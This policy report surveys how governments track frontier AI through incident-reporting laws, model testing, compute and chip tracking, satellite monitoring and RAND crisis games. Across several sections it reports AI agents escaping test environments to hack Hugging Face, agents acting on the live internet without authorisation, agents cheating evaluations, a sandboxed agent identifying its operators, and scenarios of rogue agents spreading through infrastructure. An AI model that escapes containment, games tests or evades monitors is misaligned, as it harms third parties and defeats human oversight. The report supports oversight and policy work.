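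California's deadline is longer, and it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer might reasonably conclude that the law did not require a report.

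The federal government uses a much broader definition, but only in voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling accidents while companies train and test AI agents. The practices cover any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask companies to share both with CAISI and the NSA. The break-in that might escape California's law would qualify here, but the guidance would not require the company to report it.

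In the United States, one large state has a narrow reporting requirement for AI companies, a second is about to take effect in another, and the national government has made a broad request for voluntary reporting. A company that followed all three would give officials a good picture of its AI systems. The national government will learn least from a company that does only what the law requires, because reports required by state law go to state offices.

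### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then assess the safeguards, and an independent board committee will receive the auditors' reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

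The accord could improve safety inside the companies, but it does little to inform the government, because each company's reports go to its own board. It includes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so results from different companies may not be comparable. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. More than a month after the ceremony, the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did, according to ABC News.

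Some companies have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company and see information it would not normally publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to do this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed that evaluators with inside access can know a great deal that governments do not. A pledge would be more useful to officials if it specified which findings the evaluator may report directly to a government without asking the company first.

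### Whistleblowers and foreign models

Employees may know about a danger that their company has chosen not to report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool. CNAS wants Congress to pass stronger nationwide protections for whistleblowers. But officials cannot count on receiving tips from employees, and they still need technical staff who can judge whether an allegation is true.

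None of these channels reaches a foreign developer that has no reason to cooperate. But a government can run its own tests on foreign open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone with enough computing power can examine it without permission. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

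AISI also found that recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments still need intelligence services to learn about models that foreign companies or armies keep to themselves, in cases where published models are a poor guide to what is coming next.

### From test results to a minister's briefing

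A minister cannot do much with a pass rate of 71.4% unless an analyst explains what the AI's ability makes possible, how confident the testers are, who else will soon have the same ability, and which decisions cannot wait.

UK AISI's findings are enough to draft such a briefing. By April 2026 a closed model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could be able to download a comparable model for free between August and November. That would give the minister a few months to help hospitals and power companies repair their systems. A good briefing would also warn that the forecast could be wrong, because the gap may change and a model that matches another on short tasks may fail at a long attack.

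The analysts also need a position in government where people will listen to them. CNAS proposes a working group led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council, with regular reports to Congress. It also wants CAISI to lead the whole government's work on AI risks.

CAISI is moving closer to the White House in a less formal way. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, described a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the AI industry. Others reply that closeness to the president might bring an obscure testing centre attention and money.

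Both could happen at once, since advisers close to the president are more likely to be heard and easier to pressure. If the centre published regularly, outsiders could compare its findings with their own, which would make such pressure easier to detect. The centre's silence since the summer is therefore more worrying than its new reporting line.

### Signposts, and why benchmarks make poor ones

Officials who receive a steady flow of results still have to decide which ones should change policy. If they decide this in advance, they will find it harder to explain away an uncomfortable result. An agreed signpost is most useful when it is paired with a planned response. For example, a government might decide to warn every operator of critical infrastructure within a week of any open-weight model completing The Last Ones.

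Participants at the FAS forum thought most benchmarks make poor signposts, even though the scores are numerical and come with every new model. They gave the example of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. A high score does not show whether a model can do a lawyer's work, let alone speed up weapons research.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once the best models pass nearly every task. UK AISI's simulations reached this point quickly. In spring 2026 only two models had finished The Last Ones, and none had solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. METR has the same problem with its time horizons. In May 2026, just as the best models reached 16 hours, it warned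 that measurements above that level were unreliable with the tasks it then had. An official who had chosen "a horizon of 40 hours" as a signpost could not have known whether a model had passed it.

Even an unsaturated test can produce different results depending on how testers run it. Most evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task. When AISI raised these limits, the agents solved harder tasks, and frontier capabilities appeared to advance at a different rate. The same model can therefore miss a signpost under a low limit and reach it under a higher one.

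Tests can also overstate what an AI system can do, because an agent that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend may receive credit for a skill it lacks. UK AISI found this kind of cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. Testers can look for it by reading the agent's record of its work, but these records are long, and UK AISI has had to build software to help people examine them.

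The best signposts are effects in the world, which are harder to game than test results. The FAS participants suggested watching for signs of increased bioweapons activity, and one speaker defined AGI by whether a system could substantially accelerate AI research. But by the time officials can see such effects, some of the harm may have happened. A government therefore also needs tests, which give an early but unreliable warning. That warning can justify cheap preparations, while confirmed events can justify expensive ones.

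### Two incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face breach tested how quickly information travels when something goes wrong. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. OpenAI's technical report and the news coverage of it give this order of events:

- **11–13 July:** AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in.
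- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the incident, which CNAS calls the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their test environment and hacking into another organisation.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports.

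OpenAI discovered that it was responsible nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim raised the alarm. A government with no private channel to OpenAI could not have learned who was behind the attack before 21 July.

The reporting laws would not have revealed the incident any sooner. Their deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which in this case was 20 July. New York's 72 hours would have run out on 23 July, the European code's five days for a cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's fifteen days on 4 August. OpenAI had already made the incident public by then. The laws would matter more for a company that preferred not to disclose an incident, although California's narrow definition of an incident might not require it to.

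Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report. Shortening the legal deadline from fifteen days to three would have saved no time, whereas better monitoring could have saved a week. Governments could also connect reports from victims with reports from developers. If an official had received Hugging Face's account on 16 July and asked every frontier company whether it was running hacking tests that week, OpenAI might have checked its own agents sooner.

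The second incident happened inside a government laboratory. During a routine hacking test in 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI declared a security incident, contained it within about an hour of discovering it and later published an account. On 1 October it described its security changes, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why the model mainly responsible behaved that way.

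UK AISI's staff knew at once whose agents were involved because they were running the test themselves, so the government did not have to wait for a company to come forward. But the institute had also created the danger it exists to detect. Testing dangerous abilities therefore carries some risk, and a government that opens a laboratory without paying for secure facilities could regret it, even if AI progress later slows.

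### The objections

AI companies complain most about delay. A May draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. A 30-day delay is a real disadvantage in a market where a competitor can catch up within weeks. But the review is voluntary and covers only the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and testers can do much of their work while the company finishes its own checks. Incident reports are a much smaller burden, since a company that has had a serious accident has to investigate it anyway.

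Companies also worry that their secrets will leak. An unreleased model would be valuable to a thief, and a report on how its safeguards failed could help an attacker. The executive order stresses protecting intellectual property, as Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The concern is reasonable, because government laboratories can also leak information. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment and asked what it could learn. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research.

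Secrecy about testing protects the companies but makes it harder for others to catch mistakes. If the test, the threshold and the result are all classified, a hospital cannot tell whether the government found no problems or did not look for any. UK AISI's workable compromise is to publish scores and a general description of its tests, but not the tasks themselves or the details of a successful attack.

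The hardest objection to answer is that governments mostly see what developers choose to show them. A company can offer an older version of a model, allow too little time for testing, or stop cooperating after an unwelcome result. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness. Officials can depend less on developers by writing private tests, examining every open-weight model and protecting employees who speak up. None of these measures would let them examine a closed model that a company has not released and does not want to discuss. Only a legal right of access would do that, but it would turn a cheap and reversible measure into the kind of compulsory testing that Clark lists among the steps a government might regret.

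## What does tracking computing power add?

A government that tests AI models learns about the ones it can obtain. If it also tracks computing power, it can learn who is able to build the next frontier model, because training one takes a very large number of chips.

Chips are easier to watch than software because a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, while the chips that trained it fill a building. Few firms can make these chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. The chips also need a lot of electricity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes sites that consume as much power as small cities. The largest of these sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but still gives observers months of notice.

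### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers determine how much compute a training run uses:

**training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is a chip's actual speed as a share of its theoretical speed. It is well below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the training run averages 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

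The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. The company in the example would pass the EU threshold after about three days and the two state thresholds after 29. Over 90 days, it would need about 3,200 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 32,000 to reach 10^26.

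An outsider rarely knows all four numbers. Sales records or satellite pictures can suggest how many chips a company has, and manufacturers publish the chips' speed. Only the company and its data-centre operator know the utilisation and how long the run lasted. A wrong guess about utilisation has a limited effect on the estimate, since a range of 30% to 50% gives between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 in the example. A bigger problem is not knowing whether the chips spent those 90 days on one model or on ten.

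### Reports from developers

Developers know all four numbers, so the simplest method is to require developers to report them. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

The United States came close to a more demanding system. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information on the largest models and computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, surveyed companies in January 2024. That September it proposed regular reports, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024):

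1. A company emails BIS each quarter if it is conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or plans one within six months. It does the same if it acquires a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second.
2. BIS replies with questions about the company's training plans, its security, who holds the trained model and what safety tests have found.
3. The company answers within 30 days, and has seven more to clarify anything that BIS does not understand.
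4. A company that later has nothing to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven quarters.

The 100,000 chips in the example have a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20, so one more chip would have made the cluster reportable, though the company would have had to report its training run either way.

The six months' notice was the most useful part of the proposal, because most other sources show only what a company has already built. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is more than the occasional email Winter and Bullock describe, but still very little for companies of this size. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year.

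The reports would have missed developers outside American jurisdiction and any model trained below the threshold. Officials would also have needed a way to check what the companies told them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. FR Tracker (2024), a site that follows federal rulemaking, lists the rule as proposed, with no effective date. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry. A later president could therefore revive the reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

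### What data-centre operators know

Many developers rent their chips from an operator, which knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. The operator may not know what the customer is computing, and a good operator deliberately avoids looking.

Biden's order would have required owners to report the location and power of their large computing clusters. The Trump administration has targeted a narrower problem, Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they are barred from importing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such rental "a path of least resistance" around the export controls.

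A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives such companies access to a large amount of compute. The rule also applies to companies based in other countries under US arms restrictions, such as Russia and Iran. It sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the utilisation in the example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to fall under the American safety laws.

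Most of the information stays with the companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Officials see the answers if they receive a licence application or open an investigation. A customer can hide behind a front company, or rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting the chips between operators is less useful for training, since chips in unconnected buildings are hard to combine for a single run.

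The checks take up operators' staff time and lose them some customers. The rule is also vulnerable to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over such rentals.

### Sales and export records

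Manufacturers and exporters already keep invoices, so their records cost little to collect. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of smuggling. It exempts buyers with American parent companies if the exporter files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the details required in these reports, including the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its processing performance and the quantity. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

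Such records show where a chip was supposed to go, but not what happened after a resale. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips were smuggled to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Manufacturers may not know who their customers are, even though there are few manufacturers. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

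Investigators using trade records find only part of the chip traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional routes between 2022 and 2025. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth to China.

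Estimates of the total are therefore rough. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which would have been 10% of the country's training capacity. High-end estimates put the share at 40%. If the higher figure is right, an official who relied on export records would have badly underestimated what Chinese developers could train.

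### Checking where a chip is

Officials can try to close this gap by checking a chip's location after the sale. The cheapest method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

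A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is not in mainland China. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. In 5 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km of the server. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

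The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made an early estimate in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found these checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but thought the best system would combine them with a small number of inspections.

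The method has several gaps. A chip that is switched off or cut off from the internet does not respond, though the missing response can show inspectors where to look. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could respond for it from an approved building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes that a chip's location does not show who is using it. For example, a Chinese company could rent a chip that has never left Malaysia.

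In early December 2026, compulsory location checks on exported chips were close to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad have some mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

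That wording leaves room for weak enforcement. The bill as drafted accepts facility inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, sensibly points out that the March text allowed "periodic" audits without saying that they must be unannounced, so a smuggler with notice could bring the chips back for the day. The March text also gave the department a year to impose the requirement, so compulsory checks might not start until the end of 2027.

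The industry has meanwhile changed its position. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March that the tracking mandates were "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports a chip's identity and location, which Nvidia can verify when BIS inspects.

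TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses. Until Congress acts, officials also depend on data from Nvidia, which earns money from every chip it sells.

### Watching data centres from above

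Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's cooperation. The research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power, compute and cost of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff find sites through news reports and satellite imagery, then study commercial satellite pictures, building permits and company statements.

Cooling equipment is one of the best clues, because AI chips produce so much heat that operators have to put the equipment outside. Epoch's staff count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the site can use, according to a news report reposted on Poliverso. The Epoch analysis *Largest AI Data Center* explains that, for most sites, they then work out the compute from peak power and the energy efficiency of common chips.

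Suppose the cooling units at a site imply a power capacity of 140 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site can then power about 100,000 chips, as in the training example. If the company has installed chips that do twice as much work for the same electricity, the estimate of its computing power will be half the true figure. A few operators disclose the number and type of their chips, which makes estimates for them more reliable.

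Satellite data can reveal a lot about data centre construction. For example, TechSpot reports that Epoch put construction costs at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at $18 billion. The method also works in countries whose companies report nothing to Washington or Brussels, and in November 2026 Epoch published a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. But satellite images do not show what the computers are doing, and the same data centre may run experiments, train models and serve customers. Small sites are also easy to miss.

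A government can use Epoch's figures for free, but it still needs analysts to check them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published methods do not explain in detail how to read the satellite images, and a rival model from the firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying clients. The analysts' work would be useful even if AI progress stalled, because electricity planners need to know where the next very large customer will appear. That makes satellite monitoring one of the stronger candidates for a no-regret measure.

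### What a FLOP count misses

All of these methods measure how much hardware there is, but governments care about what AI models can do. The relation between hardware and capabilities keeps changing because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute.

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That means efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that his team had estimated about 1.7 times a year in 2020, and guessed that the figure had since risen to about four.

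These rates determine how long a threshold stays useful. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, a company could match the example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with less than 10^26 after about 13 months. The confidence interval gives a range of eight to 23 months. The new model would be as capable and as dangerous as the first, but it would no longer reach the California or New York thresholds. Some strong models never reached them. DeepSeek's published figures imply that the base model it released in December 2024 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold.

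Companies can also improve a model without a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the better model. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore probably have put the weaker model first. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stage of training, in which a model practises solving problems, and could do this with a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more again.

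Training thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. Current models often do better when they have more time to work on a problem, and a company can run many copies at once. Generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two operations for each of the model's active parameters, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Even at 10% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the example can produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for half a million copies writing 100 tokens a second each.

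On the same assumptions, a thousand copies would need about 200 chips, too few for any satellite to detect. Compute tracking would therefore have given no warning of an incident like the breach of Hugging Face.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that governments should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Compute suits this first step because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

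The filter also keeps the reporting burden on companies that can afford it. A run like the one in the example takes a cluster that costs billions of dollars, so a university laboratory or a small start-up has nothing to report. Better algorithms help the developers with the most compute too, by letting them train more capable models on the same chips, so the most advanced models will probably continue to come from companies above the threshold.

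This defence applies to finding the most advanced models, but not to finding every model that has reached a fixed level of danger, because cheaper training lets more developers reach that level each year. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would bring in smaller companies and lose much of the filter's advantage. In the EU, the Commission can partly address this by designating a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but it first has to notice the model, which again requires testing.

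### Privacy and commercial objections

Companies have reasons beyond paperwork to dislike being tracked. A rival that knew a developer's training plans could guess when its next model would appear. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software also records how heavily each chip is working. Customer checks create lists of who rents computing power and who owns those customers. As with model testing, such information could leak, and governments can reduce the danger by collecting less. To enforce an export ban, for example, officials need to know which country a chip is in, but not what it is computing.

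Nvidia's best-known objection is that tracking could lead to "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require one. That is true, but Foster plans to propose another bill next year. It would make each advanced chip verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A chip without a valid licence would presumably not work, so customers have some reason to fear that location checks are only a first step.

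Foreign buyers may act on that fear. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether its location feature could act as a back door, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. If buyers elsewhere turned to Chinese chips to avoid American monitoring, the United States would lose the sales and could not track the chips they bought instead.

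## How does an AI crisis game work, and what have the games found?

Officials can use model tests and chip records to learn what AI systems can do and who can build the next ones. A crisis game shows how they would try to act on that knowledge in an emergency. Most AI crisis games are tabletop exercises, in which players play government officials, hear about an invented crisis and discuss how to respond.

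RAND runs a series of such games, called Infinite Potential, about crises that might arise on the way to AGI. Around the time its first report came out in October 2025, Girven, who helps run the series, counted 52 games of nine scenarios. The players had spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours on them, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour game.

### One game from start to finish

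In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four games that RAND held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. They doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so they want officials to practise responding to crises.

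Ten to sixteen people take part in each game, with no preparation needed. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A RAND facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one office, such as the Treasury, but does not have to imitate the real officeholder. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume the world is otherwise much the same.

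In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack that hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. The players question the expert, then discuss courses of action written by RAND but presented as their staff's work. They have to advise the president on how to respond while the attacker is still unknown, and on how to prevent another attack.

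The second turn is set a week later. The government has now confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players recommend new action, and the facilitator asks them to look back at their advice from the first turn. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

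A notetaker records the questions the players argued over, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they lacked. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes and write an after-action report. The report includes needs the players only implied, so its final list of needs is partly the analysts' interpretation.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second turn is the same whatever the players decide in the first. RAND Europe defines a game as a contest between independent decision makers in a situation that changes as they interact. Robot Insurgency barely fits that definition and is closer to what wargame designers call a decision game, in which players answer questions about a prompt and their answers have no consequences. This makes it quick to run, but nobody finds out whether a response would have worked.

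### How the suspect changed the response

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

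The players recognised that a government could not do all of this at once. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to cooperate closely against a rogue AI agent. In all four games, several players therefore wanted the government to invest in ways of analysing AI-enabled attacks and identifying the attacker quickly. They also wanted to know who owned an AI agent, and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. But fear of further attacks inclined them to act aggressively before they knew.

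The players looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

This is a weaker test than being better than inaction in every future. Isolating a data centre may help against any attacker, but if it turns out to be clean, its customers have lost their service for nothing. Stronger cyberdefences come closer to meeting the stricter test, since they protect against ordinary criminals even without an AI crisis.

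### What the players wished they had

In every game, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they tried to decide what to unplug first, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough. Private companies own most of these machines, and foreign manufacturers make many of the robots among them, so the government would need help from both.

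Once the players knew AI agents were responsible, they asked for ways to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics indiscriminately. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and ways to deter other countries from exploiting the emergency. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI.

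Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage, because the agents had already spread so far. That is a strong reason to prepare early. It also means that much of what the players asked for would come too late if the government waited until the second turn to try it.

Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and players in both disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some thought the threat might justify encouraging people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The written summary does not always make clear when a point came up in only some of the games. Smith and colleagues list secure communications among the needs that "many participants" expressed, but in their detailed account they attribute the argument for it to players in one game.

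### What recurs in RAND's other scenarios

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games' scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about job losses and the dangers of AI, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again had difficulty identifying the attacker, as they struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act. They also saw that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

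In other games, the players were unsure what the technology could do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games that begin with news of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. The players could not give useful advice without judging whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and to have a settled way of working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

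European officials had the same problem in the German, Dutch and French exercises. Shamir and colleagues gave them a fictional AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. They also had only the developer's account of the model's risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so controlling FlowGPT would no longer have solved the problem. The officials also lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one.

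Players in Two Moonshots drew opposite conclusions from the same briefing because they held different beliefs, so more information would not have settled every argument. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players' definitions of AGI also affected how urgent they thought the decision was. A president who heard only one of these groups would receive confident advice, but the other group would have advised differently.

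Players in the biological scenario had a different priority, ranking better disease surveillance and early warning as the top capability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games in which 119 players faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made existing attackers more effective, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Better surveillance is among the stronger candidates for a no-regret measure in the series, because it would also help against a natural outbreak.

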